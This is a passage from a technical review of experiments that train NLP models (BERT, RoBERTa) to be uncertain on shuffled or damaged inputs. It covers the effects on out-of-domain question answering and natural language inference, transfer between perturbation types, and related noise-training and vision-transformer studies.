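SNLI is a mild test of accuracy on new data, because models trained on MNLI do well on it even though its sentences describe photographs, unlike most of MNLI's. ANLI is much harder, because annotators wrote its examples to fool models of this kind, and on two of its three parts the scores are below the 33% expected from guessing. Each part has only 1,000 to 1,200 examples, so a single score has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. Gains and losses of this size could easily be noise, so the penalty did not clearly help or harm accuracy.

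The extra "invalid" label produced a larger change. Al-Negheimish and colleagues tested their MNLI model on HANS, a dataset designed to detect when inference models rely on shared words. "The nurse beside the pilot slept" does not entail "The pilot slept", even though the second sentence is a continuous piece of the first. On non-entailed pairs of this type, BERT's accuracy rose from 0.6% with normal training to 38.1% with the extra label. On non-entailed pairs where the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, it rose from 2.7% to 11.5%. Accuracy on the entailed pairs of both types stayed above 99%.

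This is evidence that training on shuffled text can weaken a shortcut, but the model still did worse than random guessing between HANS's two possible answers. Al-Negheimish and colleagues don't explain how they scored an "invalid" answer on HANS. If they counted it as "not entailed", some of the improvement may have come from the model labelling valid sentences "invalid". On a third type of pair, where the hypothesis reuses the premise's words in any order, accuracy on the entailed examples dropped, which they call surprising.

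HANS depends on word order, which the training also emphasised. Data from a new domain usually differs in many other ways, such as topic, question style and text layout.

### The question-answering experiment

Shinoda and colleagues tested the penalty directly on new domains. They chose question answering because its inputs contain a question and a passage of several sentences, so they could damage the order of sentences as well as words. They chose their four perturbations because earlier work had found a question-answering model relatively insensitive to them.

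They trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on SQuAD for two epochs under six conditions. One had no penalty, four had a penalty on a single perturbation, and the last summed all four penalties, each with its own λ. They ran every condition with three random seeds and reported the averages.

The five new domains came from a collection that Fisch, Talmor and colleagues (2019), in *MRQA 2019 Shared Task*, put into a common format, in which every answer is a span of the passage:

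- HotpotQA has questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs.
- NewsQA has questions about CNN articles.
- TriviaQA pairs quiz questions with text from the web.
- Natural Questions pairs real Google queries with parts of Wikipedia pages.
- SearchQA pairs clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* with search-engine snippets.

They also used two adversarial versions of SQuAD, AddSent and AddOneSent, which add a misleading sentence to each passage. AddSent is harder because it tries several sentences and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most.

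The penalty did not noticeably lower F1 on ordinary SQuAD questions. BERT scored 88.0 or 88.1 in every condition, and RoBERTa scored between 91.2 and 91.4. The next table shows F1 on SQuAD questions with each type of damage, before and after training with the penalty on that type.

| Damage | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function words deleted | 54.2 → 22.2 | 61.0 → 14.5 | 28.1 |
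| Question deleted | 10.2 → 5.9 | 11.3 → 7.0 | 0.1 |
| Words shuffled | 26.5 → 16.2 | 29.3 → 12.1 | 10.8 |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.9 → 83.9 | 87.3 → 17.0 | 53.2 |

The penalty worked as designed in seven of the eight cases, raising the entropy on the damaged questions to its maximum of 11.9 nats. It also brought most scores closer to the human ones. With shuffled sentences, however, RoBERTa's score fell to 17.0, well below the human score of 53.2 on the same questions.

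The exception was BERT with shuffled sentences, where the entropy stayed at 1.48 nats. Shinoda and colleagues traced this to the choice of λ. As they varied λ, BERT's scores on intact and shuffled passages rose and fell together, which suggests that BERT could not distinguish the two. A strong penalty would therefore have hurt it on intact passages too. Because they chose λ by the score on intact SQuAD, they ended up with the smallest value they tried, 0.01, which was too weak to have an effect. They suggested that BERT's pretraining may be responsible, because it included predicting whether one piece of text follows another, and RoBERTa's did not. BERT's results for shuffled sentences are little evidence of what an effective penalty would do.

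### Results on new domains and misleading passages

None of the conditions raised accuracy on any new dataset by as much as one point. All scores below are F1.

| Model and penalty | SQuAD | HotpotQA | NewsQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SearchQA | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no penalty | 91.2 | 66.5 | 64.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 30.7 | 62.6 | 72.0 |
| Function words deleted | 91.4 | 66.6 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 61.4 | 26.8 | 62.4 | 71.6 |
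| Question deleted | 91.2 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 31.5 | 61.9 | 71.6 |
| Words shuffled | 91.2 | 66.7 | 64.6 | 62.2 | 57.0 | 23.6 | 61.5 | 70.8 |
| Sentences shuffled | 91.3 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 61.4 | **17.5** | 28.6 | 62.2 | 71.6 |
| All four | 91.3 | 66.5 | 63.6 | 60.6 | **25.3** | **14.4** | 61.9 | 71.4 |
| BERT, no penalty | 88.0 | 60.6 | 55.8 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 27.3 | 50.8 | 62.1 |
| All four | 88.0 | 60.7 | 55.3 | 57.9 | 56.9 | 28.0 | 50.7 | 62.2 |

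The two models, five penalties and five new domains give 50 comparisons with normal training. The largest gain was 0.8 points, for RoBERTa on SearchQA when the penalty was applied to inputs with the question deleted. This is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.9 points between seeds for normally trained RoBERTa on SearchQA. On NewsQA, RoBERTa's gains from the penalties on shuffled words and shuffled sentences were larger than the standard deviations between seeds, but were only 0.3 and 0.4 points. On the adversarial sets, the largest gain in 20 comparisons was 0.1 points.

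Some losses were far larger. RoBERTa lost 44 points on Natural Questions after training with shuffled sentences, and 36 points after training with all four perturbations. With all four, it also lost more than half of its score on SearchQA. Its scores on HotpotQA hardly changed in any condition. BERT's losses on Natural Questions were small but consistent. It lost 2.9 points with function words deleted and 2.4 with words shuffled, and the standard deviations across seeds in those cases were about 0.5 or less.

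The RoBERTa model that collapsed on Natural Questions scored 91.3 on SQuAD, slightly above normal training, so a developer could not have detected the problem from SQuAD scores. Shinoda and colleagues chose λ using only SQuAD, and a smaller value might have avoided the collapse. But a smaller value might also have had no effect, as the results for BERT with too weak a penalty suggest.

The experiment covered two small encoder models and one training dataset, and every answer was a span of the passage. Shinoda and colleagues left multiple-choice questions and models that write their own answers to future work. On new domains they measured F1 but neither entropy nor calibration, so the penalty may have improved the models' calibration there without improving their answers.

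### A flat output can still reveal the answer

The results on damaged SQuAD questions may help explain why accuracy did not improve. After BERT was trained on questions with function words deleted, its entropy on such questions reached the maximum of 11.9 nats, which means it gave almost equal probability to every position in the passage. It still scored 22.2 F1, whereas a model with no information about the answer would score close to zero.

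Both can be true because the score depends only on which span has the highest probability, however small its lead. Suppose the model gives one start position twice the probability of each of the other 383, and does the same for one end position. The total entropy is then 11.899 nats, compared with a maximum of 11.901, and both round to 11.9. The model still returns the slightly favored span, which may well be right. Removing the lead would reduce the loss by only 0.002 times λ, so the penalty does almost nothing to remove it.

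The penalty therefore made BERT less confident without fully removing its ability to find the right answer. Someone who saw only its answers, without the probabilities, could not tell that it was unsure. Some of its score is legitimate, because people scored 28.1 on the same kind of damage, and the drop from 54.2 shows that the penalty did stop the model from giving many right answers. But if the features that survive the damage still lead the model to right answers, it is still using them.

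Training can increase d, the fall in the probability of the model's answer after the damage, in two ways. The model can come to depend on the feature that the damage removes, or it can learn to recognise the damage and spread its probability more evenly across the possible answers, while answering intact questions as before. The hope behind the penalty was that a large d would show reliance on the missing feature.

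The second route appears to be what happened, although nobody looked inside the models to confirm it. BERT's entropy on intact SQuAD questions was 1.41 nats after training with all four penalties and 1.38 after normal training. RoBERTa's was 1.14 and 1.13. Their F1 scores on those questions did not change either. If the models had switched to different evidence, their results on new domains or on the adversarial sets would probably have changed.

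A smaller experiment by Al-Negheimish and colleagues also suggests that recognising damage and relying on word order are separate abilities. They first trained BERT to tell intact Wikipedia sentences from shuffled ones. They then built it into a model for DROP, a reading dataset with many questions about numbers, and trained that model in the normal way. The model still gave the same answers when they shuffled the words in the questions.

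### Why some datasets collapsed and others did not

If the model learned to check for damage, that would explain why accuracy didn't improve. It could also explain the losses, if the model misclassified some valid passages as damaged. After training with shuffled sentences, RoBERTa scored 17.5 on Natural Questions, close to the 17.0 it scored on SQuAD passages with shuffled sentences. One would expect roughly that score if the model treated nearly every Natural Questions passage as shuffled. Its entropy on those passages would show whether it did, but Shinoda and colleagues reported entropy only for SQuAD.

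One possible explanation is that the affected datasets contain disjointed text, as SearchQA does. For *SearchQA*, Dunn, Sagun and colleagues (2017) collected an average of 49.6 search snippets per question, and Fisch and colleagues joined them and cut the result at 800 tokens. The snippets do not follow from one another, and search engines often cut them off mid-sentence.

Results on the other datasets contradict this explanation. TriviaQA also uses text from the web, and one passage in the copy on Hugging Face has a video title followed by "Want to watch this again later?" and an invitation to sign in. But RoBERTa's score on TriviaQA fell by only 1.3 points after training with shuffled sentences and by 2.1 with all four perturbations. HotpotQA joins separate Wikipedia paragraphs, and the adversarial sets add a sentence that doesn't belong, but scores on these datasets didn't drop noticeably.

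Natural Questions should have been the safest of the five. Its passages come from Wikipedia, like SQuAD's, and their average length of 153 tokens is the closest to SQuAD's 137. Many are coherent prose. Their format differs, though, because Fisch and colleagues kept each passage as a section of a web page. One passage on Hugging Face is a normal paragraph about the drawing program CorelDraw, except that it has HTML paragraph tags at each end and spaces around its brackets and hyphens. Another is the raw HTML of a table about a soul single, with tags around every cell. These two examples show the format but not how common tables are.

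The questions also differ. People typed them into a search engine, and the one about CorelDraw, "which is the latest version of corel draw", has no capital letters or question mark. Short queries like this may resemble SQuAD questions with their function words deleted. That would fit BERT's loss of 2.9 points in that condition, but RoBERTa lost only 0.4 points.

So the collapse on Natural Questions probably has more to do with surface format than with the order of ideas. Spacing is one possible cause. In Shinoda and colleagues' example of shuffled words, the brackets have spaces on both sides, as they do in the CorelDraw passage. RoBERTa's tokenizer records whether a space comes before a word or punctuation mark, but BERT's does not. If the program that shuffled sentences also changed the spacing, RoBERTa could have used the spacing to recognise shuffled passages, while BERT could not. That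 would explain both why BERT failed to tell shuffled passages from unshuffled ones and why RoBERTa collapsed on Natural Questions. This is a guess, because the paper prints no example of shuffled sentences. Repeating the experiment with identical spacing in all passages would test it.

The results with the question deleted fit the broader idea. The penalty worked on that perturbation for both models, and it lowered scores by no more than 0.7 points on any new domain or adversarial set. A missing question is easy to recognise, and every valid input in the test sets has a question, so a check for a missing one should never flag a valid input.

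### The explanation from unnatural inputs

Shinoda and colleagues offered a simpler explanation. Passages with shuffled words or deleted questions do not occur naturally, so training a model to be unsure on them may have no useful effect on natural text. They drew on *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021), which deals with methods that measure a word's importance by removing it and recording how far the model's confidence falls. The difference d is one such measure.

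Hase and colleagues argue that such measures are hard to interpret because the model was not trained on inputs with words removed. Their example is a BERT model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure how much a word matters, an analyst replaces it with a mask token and compares the two predictions. Because the mask never appeared in training, the model did not learn from the data how to respond to it. The prediction on the masked input, and therefore the importance score, depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the random starting weights and the training settings.

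This argument undermines d from the start, and the penalty does not fix the problem. Training on damaged inputs makes them familiar to the model, but its response to them then reflects the target the researchers set. If that target is maximum entropy, d will be large regardless of which features the model uses on intact text.

The unnaturalness of the inputs explains the lack of improvement better than it explains the losses. If no valid text resembled the damaged text, the penalty would have had no effect on new domains, but a loss of 44 points means that the training did affect the model's responses to natural text. The unfamiliarity of the inputs may help explain the losses too. SQuAD passages contain no table markup, so RoBERTa could not learn from the training data whether such markup belongs with intact or damaged text. If its response to markup therefore depends on chance differences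 between training runs, the results should vary from seed to seed. The standard deviation on Natural Questions did rise, from 0.4 points with normal training to 3.9 with shuffled sentences and 4.6 with all four perturbations.

As a next step, Shinoda and colleagues proposed perturbations that produce more natural text, such as masked language modelling, in which a model fills gaps in a sentence with plausible words. Such text would be harder to recognise from its surface, so the model being trained would have to rely more on its content. But the text would also be more likely to have a right answer, and training the model to be unsure would then be a mistake.

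Hase and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they trained models on damaged text with the opposite goal, which was to keep answering correctly. They added a second copy of each training example with at least half of its words removed at random (95% in some copies) and kept the original label. The models learned to answer correctly from the remaining words, and their accuracy on intact text fell by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. The comparison with Shinoda and colleagues is loose because the tasks and the damage differ. Still, accuracy on familiar, intact text barely changed whether models were trained to answer damaged inputs or to doubt them, which suggests that a model can learn either response without changing much about how it handles that text.

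## Why doubt learned on one perturbation often fails to appear on another

If the penalty teaches a model to recognise damage, its effect on new kinds of damage should depend on what the model has learned to recognise. Shinoda and colleagues tested whether training on one type of damage changes behaviour on another (cross-perturbation transfer). They took the models they had trained with the penalty on one type and measured their entropy on all four types. Training on one type usually did not change behaviour on the others.

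### Training on one type, testing on four

The table gives average entropy on SQuAD questions in nats, out of a maximum of 11.9. Bold marks the damage used in training.

| Model and penalty | Intact | Function words deleted | Question deleted | Words shuffled | Sentences shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no penalty | 1.38 | 3.43 | 7.03 | 3.53 | 1.43 |
| Function words deleted | 1.37 | **11.9** | 7.1 | 10.48 | 1.41 |
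| Question deleted | 1.37 | 3.69 | **11.9** | 4.31 | 1.41 |
| Words shuffled | 1.37 | 11.87 | 7.43 | **11.9** | 1.41 |
| Sentences shuffled | 1.43 | 3.65 | 7.94 | 3.82 | **1.48** |
| RoBERTa, no penalty | 1.13 | 3.17 | 8.29 | 2.76 | 1.45 |
| Function words deleted | 1.10 | **11.9** | 9.05 | 11.89 | 1.44 |
| Question deleted | 1.12 | 2.94 | **11.9** | 2.59 | 1.42 |
| Words shuffled | 1.13 | 8.95 | 8.51 | **11.9** | 2.38 |
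| Sentences shuffled | 1.09 | 2.27 | 9.08 | 11.9 | **11.9** |

Uncertainty transfers poorly between question deletion and other kinds of damage. After BERT learned to be unsure when the question was missing, its entropy on questions without function words rose from 3.43 to 3.69, a change within the variation between random seeds. Training on other kinds of damage never raised entropy on missing questions by as much as one nat.

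Doubt learned on one of the two kinds of word-level damage carries over to the other. Training BERT on text with function words deleted raised its entropy on shuffled text from 3.53 to 10.48, and training it on shuffled text raised its entropy on text with function words deleted to 11.87. RoBERTa shows the same pattern, although its runs differed a lot when it was trained on shuffled text and tested on text with function words deleted (entropy 8.95, standard deviation 2.74).

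Transfer was most lopsided between sentence shuffling and word shuffling. RoBERTa models trained on sentence shuffling reached the full entropy of 11.9 nats on shuffled words, as if they had trained on shuffled words directly. Training on shuffled words raised entropy under sentence shuffling only from 1.45 to 2.38 nats.

BERT never learned to distinguish shuffled sentences from intact ones, so its results for that damage are not evidence about transfer. Without them, the table has 18 pairings of one type of training damage with a different type of test damage. Entropy rose by more than five nats in five of these pairings and by less than one nat in the other 13.

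Even where the doubt carried over, models often kept their right answers. BERT's entropy on shuffled words rose to 10.48 nats, but its F1 fell only from 26.5 to 24.2, compared with 16.2 after direct training on shuffled words. Nearly flat predictions can still give the right span slightly more probability than the others, as they did after direct training. RoBERTa's doubt transferred more thoroughly from shuffled sentences to shuffled words, and its F1 fell from 29.3 to 10.0.

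### Shared traces

The model may learn to detect a feature that damaged inputs have and intact ones lack. Its doubt would then carry over to other kinds of damage that produce the same feature. Shinoda and colleagues did not test this, but their table offers a partial check.

Under this idea, transfer can run in only one direction. Suppose damage A leaves two traces, u and v, while damage B leaves only v. A model trained on B has to detect v, so it will also be less confident on A. A model trained on A can detect u alone, in which case it will miss B. The penalty won't push it to learn v as well, because its predictions on A are already flat.

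Most of the results in the table fit this explanation. Shuffling words and deleting function words both put words next to unusual neighbours, as in "an Carolina the Super 10 American" and "Panthers 24 earn third Super Bowl title". Only removing the question leaves an empty slot. Shuffling sentences keeps each sentence intact, so it creates almost no unusual neighbours for a model to detect. But a model trained on shuffled sentences has to use some feature of how sentences connect, and shuffling the words within sentences disrupts those connections too.

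One result fits this account badly. Function words such as "their", "this" and "but" help connect sentences, so a RoBERTa model that had learned to check those connections should have become less confident on text without function words. Instead, its entropy on that text fell from 3.17 to 2.27, which means it became slightly more confident.

Odd spacing fits that result better, and it might also explain the collapse on Natural Questions. The printed example of shuffled words has odd spaces around its brackets, while the example without function words has no brackets. If the shuffled sentences had the same odd spacing, a model that detected it would react to shuffled words but not to missing function words, as RoBERTa did. A model trained on shuffled words could have relied on unusual neighbouring words instead, which would explain why it hardly reacted to shuffled sentences. Both explanations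 depend on a trace shared between perturbations, but the table isn't enough to identify which trace it was.

The table is evidence against the idea that the model learns something like "this question can't be answered". If it did, the doubt should spread most readily to missing questions, which people found hardest. But after training on deleted function words, BERT's entropy rose by about seven nats on shuffled words and by only 0.07 on missing questions, where it could have risen by almost five.

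BERT may have been fairly unsure about every shuffled question, or it may have been at maximum entropy on about five in six and as confident as before on the rest. Either could give the average of 10.48 nats in the table. An all-or-nothing detector would produce the second pattern, so the entropies of individual questions would help test the detector explanation.

### Wider transfer with an "invalid" label

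Gupta and colleagues, who added an "invalid" label, reached a more encouraging conclusion, writing that mitigation "can be transferable". They trained a model on one of their nine transformations at a time and counted how many examples of each type it rejected. The full results from the appendix are shown here as rounded percentages, with rows for the training transformation and columns for the test transformation.

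| | Sort | Reverse | Shuffle | CopySort | Replace | Repeat | Drop | CopyOne | PBSMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | **100** | 100 | 99 | 99 | 41 | 77 | 29 | 89 | 49 |
| Reverse | 99 | **100** | 99 | 98 | 33 | 75 | 18 | 87 | 46 |
| Shuffle | 100 | 100 | **100** | 99 | 49 | 81 | 33 | 84 | 52 |
| CopySort | 75 | 78 | 68 | **100** | 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Replace | 50 | 87 | 49 | 4 | **99** | 45 | 19 | 36 | 65 |
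| Repeat | 81 | 97 | 79 | 99 | 22 | **100** | 33 | 99 | 58 |
| Drop | 91 | 95 | 94 | 98 | 83 | 99 | **95** | 98 | 42 |
| CopyOne | 55 | 80 | 50 | 11 | 45 | 56 | 16 | **100** | 13 |
| PBSMT | 25 | 41 | 21 | 37 | 77 | 65 | 59 | 79 | **99** |

The models rejected 99% of inputs with the type of damage they had trained on and, on average, 60% of inputs with other types. Transfer between types ranged from complete to none. Sort, Reverse and Shuffle are nearly the same type of damage, since all three put the same words in the wrong order, and models trained on any one of them rejected at least 98.6% of inputs damaged by the other two.

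Drop, which deletes half the words, shows the same kind of asymmetry as sentence shuffling. A model trained on Drop rejected 91% of sorted examples, but a model trained on Sort rejected only 29% of examples with words dropped. The remaining words keep their original order after Drop, so unusual neighbours appear only at the gaps. A model that can detect those should easily detect a sorted sentence, where nearly every neighbour is wrong. Drop was also the hardest damage to learn, and a model trained directly on it rejected 95% of examples with words dropped.

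CopySort reuses the words of the first text, while Replace brings in random words, so the two leave nearly opposite traces. Models trained on one caught 1% or 4% of the other, depending on which was used for training.

Training on subtler damage does not always transfer better, however. PBSMT, the crude translation system, produced the text that people were least likely to call meaningless, but a model trained on it rejected only 21% of shuffled examples. PBSMT's output probably has the wrong content more often than the wrong word order, which would explain both this low rate and the model's better result on Replace, where it rejected 77%.

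Some results have no obvious explanation. A model trained on Replace detected 87% of reversed sentences but only 50% of sorted ones, although both contain the original words in the wrong order. A shared trace is also easy to think of after seeing the numbers, so a stricter test would measure the traces first, for example by counting rare word pairs and words absent from the other text, and predict the transfer from their overlap.

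Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from the choice of perturbations. Shinoda and colleagues chose four that each remove a different feature, while several of the nine in Gupta and colleagues' set are similar to one another. For the perturbations that appear in both papers, the RoBERTa results agree. Doubt learned on inputs with deleted words carried over almost completely to inputs with shuffled words, but it carried over less well in the other direction.

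The training method may matter too. An "invalid" label gives the model a single output for all damage, which only has to score higher than the others. To minimise the penalty, the model must make every possible answer equally likely, including any that the surviving features still favour. Neither paper compared how well the two methods transfer on the same damage.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues also claim that their version of the label generalises to new text. Their MNLI model rejected between 93.9% and 100% of shuffled pairs from ANLI, which it had not trained on, and no more than 1.4% of the intact ones, but the shuffling was the same kind as in training. The low rate of false alarms still suggests that broken word order, unlike formatting, is a fairly dependable sign of damage across datasets.

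They had less success with SWAG, a multiple-choice test in which a model picks the most likely ending for a short scene. They added "is invalid." as an answer during training and removed it for the test. Shuffling the endings brought the model close to random guessing, as they had hoped, but shuffling the first sentence of the scene made little difference. A model trained on SWAG could choose the right ending for 60% of scenes without that sentence, so shuffling it removed little that the model needed.

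### Training for right answers under noise

More research has gone into training models to keep answering correctly when the input contains typing errors or other noise. This aim is the opposite of the penalty's, but it raises the same question of whether training on one kind of noise transfers to another. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) trained translation models on text with one or more kinds of noise and no clean sentences. The natural errors came from collections of real mistakes, such as those corrected on Wikipedia. The table gives French-to-English BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

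| Training text | Clean | Letters swapped | Letters scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 10.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Swapped | 39.0 | 42.6 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 16.4 |
| Scrambled | 39.5 | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Typos | 38.5 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural | 28.8 | 12.5 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled and typos | 39.2 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
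| Scrambled and natural | 36.9 | 39.0 | 38.6 | 6.7 | 33.9 |
| Typos and natural | 38.5 | 17.3 | 1.5 | 38.6 | 34.7 |
| All three | 37.0 | 36.9 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on fully scrambled words also prepared the model for words with two neighbouring letters swapped, but training on swaps did not prepare it for scrambling. Here, the ability to handle damage transferred from the heavier kind to the lighter. In the clearest cases, doubt transferred the other way, from shuffled sentences to shuffled words and from Drop to Sort. The two patterns are compatible because a model that has learned to do without letter order can handle any reordering, and a model that has learned to detect faint signs of damage can also detect strong ones.

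Belinkov and Bisk examined the weights of a model that reads each word through filters that combine neighbouring letters. After training on scrambled words, the weights within each filter were almost equal, so the filters came close to averaging the letters and ignoring their order. Ignoring order doesn't help with keyboard typos, which change the letters themselves, and the model's score on typos fell from 8.3 to 3.1.

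None of the artificial noise helped much with natural errors. In a sample of about 40 German mistakes, 34% came from the sound of the words and 32% were missing letters, and the artificial noise reproduced neither. But a different choice of noise can help more. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) used a mixture of four kinds, including inserted letters, and raised the score on German text full of natural errors from 12.49 to 23.34. Depending on the language, the mixture recovered between 20% and 50% of the score lost to natural errors. It had no clear effect on MTNT, another test of noisy translation.

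Training on one kind of noise can also make a model worse on others. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained image classifiers against five kinds of attack, each of which searches for a small change that will cause an error. Training against strong elastic warping of the image generally improved accuracy under strong warping and reduced it under all the other attacks. Kang and colleagues also show that the apparent transfer depends on attack strength, and advise testing each kind at a range of strengths. Shinoda and colleagues used a single strength for each perturbation, so a milder shuffle might have given different results.

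For some pairs of perturbations, no model can resist both well. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove this for a simple task with two labels in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Each input is an image with one strong clue and many weak ones, arranged in a grid. An attacker who shifts the image can hide the strong clue among the weak ones, so a model that resists shifts has to ignore the places where that clue might be. It then depends on the weak clues, and a little noise in every position can make those point to the wrong label.

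That argument does not carry over directly to doubt. A model can react to one trace and still react to another, and RoBERTa reached maximum entropy on all four perturbations at once. The more likely problem is false alarms, since each added trace gives the model another way to mistake valid text for damaged text.

### Transfer between changes in meaning, and larger models

In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) studied a wider range of changes. Their RoBERTa-large model judges whether a table of facts supports a sentence. They altered the sentence in five ways and trained the model further on 500 examples of one change at a time. Some changes leave the correct label the same, while others can reverse it, as when "over 5 years" becomes "over 10 years". Scores are accuracy in percent.

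| Further training on | Original test | Typos | Negation | Numbers | Places | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7 | 57.3 | 46.9 | 67.2 | 70.2 | 67.1 |
| Typos | 75.3 | 59.2 | 43.7 | 64.3 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Negation | 66.9 | 52.8 | 71.9 | 69.6 | 69.7 | 62.4 |
| Numbers | 62.1 | 47.3 | 49.6 | 85.4 | 83.0 | 57.6 |
| Places | 55.8 | 47.4 | 53.9 | 84.6 | 86.1 | 53.5 |
| Paraphrases | 73.6 | 58.3 | 40.8 | 70.3 | 67.8 | 66.8 |

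Training on changed numbers helped almost as much with changed places as training on changed places did, and the reverse also held. Both changes swap one fact in the sentence for another, so the model may have learned to compare the sentence with the table more closely. Another possibility is that it learned to answer "contradiction" more often, which would raise both scores and lower the others if most swapped facts contradict the table. The score on the original test fell from 72.7% to 62.1% in one case and 55.8% in the other, which makes this second possibility hard to dismiss.

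Work on large language models has mostly aimed for correct answers. In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) trained six code-writing models on prompts with altered letters, words or whole sentences, alone and in combination. This usually reduced their measure of how much performance the models lose on altered prompts by about 4% to 6%. But the share of problems solved at the first attempt usually dropped by 1% to 3% compared with training on clean prompts.

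*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) found that models trained only on altered instructions often did well on ordinary ones. The benefit was substantial for models with 70 or 72 billion parameters but inconsistent for those with 7 or 8 billion. Larger models may therefore learn something more general from noise. That doesn't mean they would also learn a more general kind of doubt, because a model that can understand a damaged input has less reason to be unsure.

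### Training on several perturbations at once

Shinoda and colleagues responded to the poor transfer by penalising confidence on all four perturbations together. This works for the perturbations included in training. RoBERTa reached an entropy of 11.9 nats on all four, and BERT did so on all but shuffled sentences, which it still could not detect.

The combined penalty removed fewer right answers than training on one type of damage alone. On shuffled sentences, RoBERTa scored 34.8 F1 after the combined training and 17.0 after training on that damage alone. On inputs with deleted function words, BERT scored 31.1 and 22.2. Entropy was at its maximum in all four cases, so a developer who checked only entropy would have seen no difference.

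The combined results don't show how models respond to types of damage they weren't trained on, because Shinoda and colleagues tested these models on the same four types used in training. The same is true of the high rejection rates that Gupta and colleagues reported after training on all nine transformations, because they tested on new examples of those same nine.

Training on more kinds of noise did not produce a general ability to cope with noise in Belinkov and Bisk's experiments, which measured accuracy rather than doubt. Models trained on two of the three broad classes of noise did no better, or only slightly better, on the third than a model trained on clean text. Training on scrambling and typos gave 18.7 on natural errors, against 17.4 for clean training. Scrambling and natural errors gave 6.7 on typos, against 8.3, and typos and natural errors gave 1.5 on scrambled words, against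 1.7.

The equivalent experiment for doubt would hold out whole families of damage, because holding out a single type is too easy a test. If researchers trained a model on Sort and Shuffle and tested it on Reverse, they would see almost perfect transfer. A model trained on either one alone already detects more than 99% of reversed sentences, but no more than a third of the examples with words dropped.

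Suitable families of damage might be wrong word order, missing words, foreign words, sentences out of order and a missing question. Researchers would train on four of them, test on the fifth, and repeat this for each family in turn. They would need to give damaged and intact text the same spacing and punctuation, so that the model could not rely on artifacts of the program that damaged the text. They would also need to count false alarms on valid text from new domains. They would need to measure both entropy and F1, because one can change without the other.

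If a model trained only on the other four families became unsure when the question was missing, that would be good evidence that it had learned to judge whether a question can be answered. If its entropy barely changed from its level before training, as happened in every single-perturbation test that Shinoda and colleagues ran, the model would have learned only to recognise the kinds of damage it was trained on.

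## Related penalties that improved accuracy: image models and bias correction

The penalty did not improve accuracy on new data in question answering, but related methods have done so in other tasks. The most similar method trains image classifiers to make less confident predictions on scrambled photographs. Another softens the training labels of ordinary sentences that a model can classify using a known shortcut. More recent methods reward vision-language models for responding differently when part of the image is hidden.

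### Scrambled photographs

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. In *Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) scrambled images by shuffling blocks of the image, rotating each block by a random multiple of 90 degrees, or replacing the centre of the image with patches from its edges. They chose block sizes that kept the model's patches whole, just as shuffling a sentence keeps its words whole.

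The results resembled those on text. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, classified 84.1% of intact photographs correctly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. When 32-pixel blocks of each photograph were shuffled, it still classified 57.8% correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. Some of this accuracy came from the blocks lining up with the model's patches, since it was only 32.9% with 24-pixel blocks, which cut across the patches. A comparable convolutional network, which does not divide images into separate patches, scored only 9.2% on shuffled images. Qin and colleagues describe most of the shuffled images as hard for people to recognise, but they did not measure human accuracy.

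### Training on scrambled images alone

Before trying a penalty, Qin and colleagues checked whether the features that survive scrambling are unreliable on new data. They trained ViT-B/16 only on scrambled images, with the original labels, and tested it on intact ones. The model trained on shuffled images scored 79.1% on ImageNet, 5 points below normal training. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, it lost 17 points, nearly half of the normal model's accuracy. So the surviving features, though almost enough for familiar photographs, were much less useful for unfamiliar kinds of picture.

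None of the text experiments with the penalty trained a model only on damaged text and then tested it on data from a new source. Gupta and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on shuffled text, but they did not test that model on data from a new source. Shinoda and colleagues did not train a model on damaged text alone. They assumed that the features that survived the damage in SQuAD would fail on news articles and quiz questions, which is still untested.

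The image result needs a control too, because a weaker model can lose far more accuracy on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet without being trained on shuffled images. In the same paper, a ViT-B/16 pretrained on 14 million images with a standard recipe scored 84.4% on ImageNet and 38.7% on ImageNet-R. With the same recipe but only 1.3 million images, it scored 79.1% and 23.0%. These drops of 5.3 and 15.7 points are almost the same as those from training on shuffled images. A fairer test would compare the shuffled-only model with a normally trained model of equal ImageNet accuracy and equal training data.

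Qin and colleagues tested how much models rely on texture, using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, models trained only on scrambled images chose the texture between 4.9 and 31.1 percentage points more often than the normal model. Scrambling destroys an object's overall shape but leaves its texture. Cartoons often keep the shape and remove the texture, so a model that depends on texture should do badly on them.

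### What the penalty did for image classifiers

Qin and colleagues then added a second term to the normal training loss. One version gives scrambled images uniform target labels, as some researchers have done with damaged text. Another version rewards distance between the model's predictions on the intact image and on the scrambled one:

loss = −ln p(y | x) − λ ‖p(· | x) − p(· | x̃)‖₂

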